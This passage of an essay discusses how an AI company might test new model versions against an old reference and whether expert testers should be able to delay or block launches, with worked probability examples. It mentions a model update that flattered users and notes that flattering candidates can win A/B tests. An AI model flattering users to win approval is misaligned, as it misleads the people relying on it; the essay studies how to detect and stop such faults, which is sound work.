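The company could divide a yearly limit among its launches, but the tests would be impractically large. Staying within 5 percent over 12 launches would require a margin of about 0.4 percent for each, and each test would need roughly 150 times as many users as a test with a 5 percent margin.

A better solution is to compare each candidate with an old version as well as the current one. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends something similar for migraine drugs, with margins based at least partly on the original evidence against a placebo. An AI company could keep its January version as a reference and require every candidate that year to be no more than 5 percent slower than it. For sycophancy, the company could have both versions answer the same prompts, which avoids keeping many users on an old model. It would still need to update the prompts and graders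 occasionally, and it should rescore the January version each time.

### Whether experts should be able to block a launch

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch, but it didn't specify how many testers have to object or who can overrule them.

A tester's impression is evidence, and a team can estimate how strong it is. Suppose 10 percent of candidates have a serious fault that the metrics miss. Testers object to 60 percent of the faulty candidates and 15 percent of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance of a serious fault is

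(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 31%

A candidate that draws no objection has about a 5 percent chance of being faulty. Most objections in this example are false alarms, but blocking the candidate is still right if shipping a faulty one does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. A short delay to investigate does much less harm than a rejection, so it is worthwhile in many more cases.

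A good A/B result may not weaken the testers' objection, and can even strengthen it. Suppose the fault is flattery, and flattering candidates win 70 percent of their A/B tests while sound ones win 40 percent. If testers object to a candidate, a win then raises the chance that it has the fault from 31 to about 44 percent, so the win is not a reason to dismiss the objection.

The strongest argument for giving experts a veto is that they can notice a problem before anyone has built a metric for it. Without a formal veto, decision-makers will usually give a precise number more weight than a vague concern, especially if the number indicates growth.

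The argument against a veto is that a few employees' tastes could override the preferences of millions of people. Testers may dislike a change in tone because they are used to the old one. Nobody can calculate a veto's error rate in advance, and people with the power to block a launch can use it in office politics. A veto also stops some good versions. If the rest of the process ships a good version 86 percent of the time and testers wrongly object to 15 percent of good versions, the company will ship only about 73 percent of them.

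A temporary veto would avoid some of these problems. Testers would write down their concerns before seeing the A/B results, with examples of the replies that worry them. An objection would delay the launch for perhaps two weeks while the team looked for the fault in a larger sample. The team could also ask other experts to compare replies from both versions without knowing which was which. If the versions were equally honest, the chance that at least nine of ten experts would call the old one more honest would be about 1 percent.

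If the investigation confirms the problem, the team can add a guardrail metric for it in later launches. If it finds nothing, someone outside the product team can end the delay and record why. After a few dozen launches, the company would have its own estimate of how often the testers are right.
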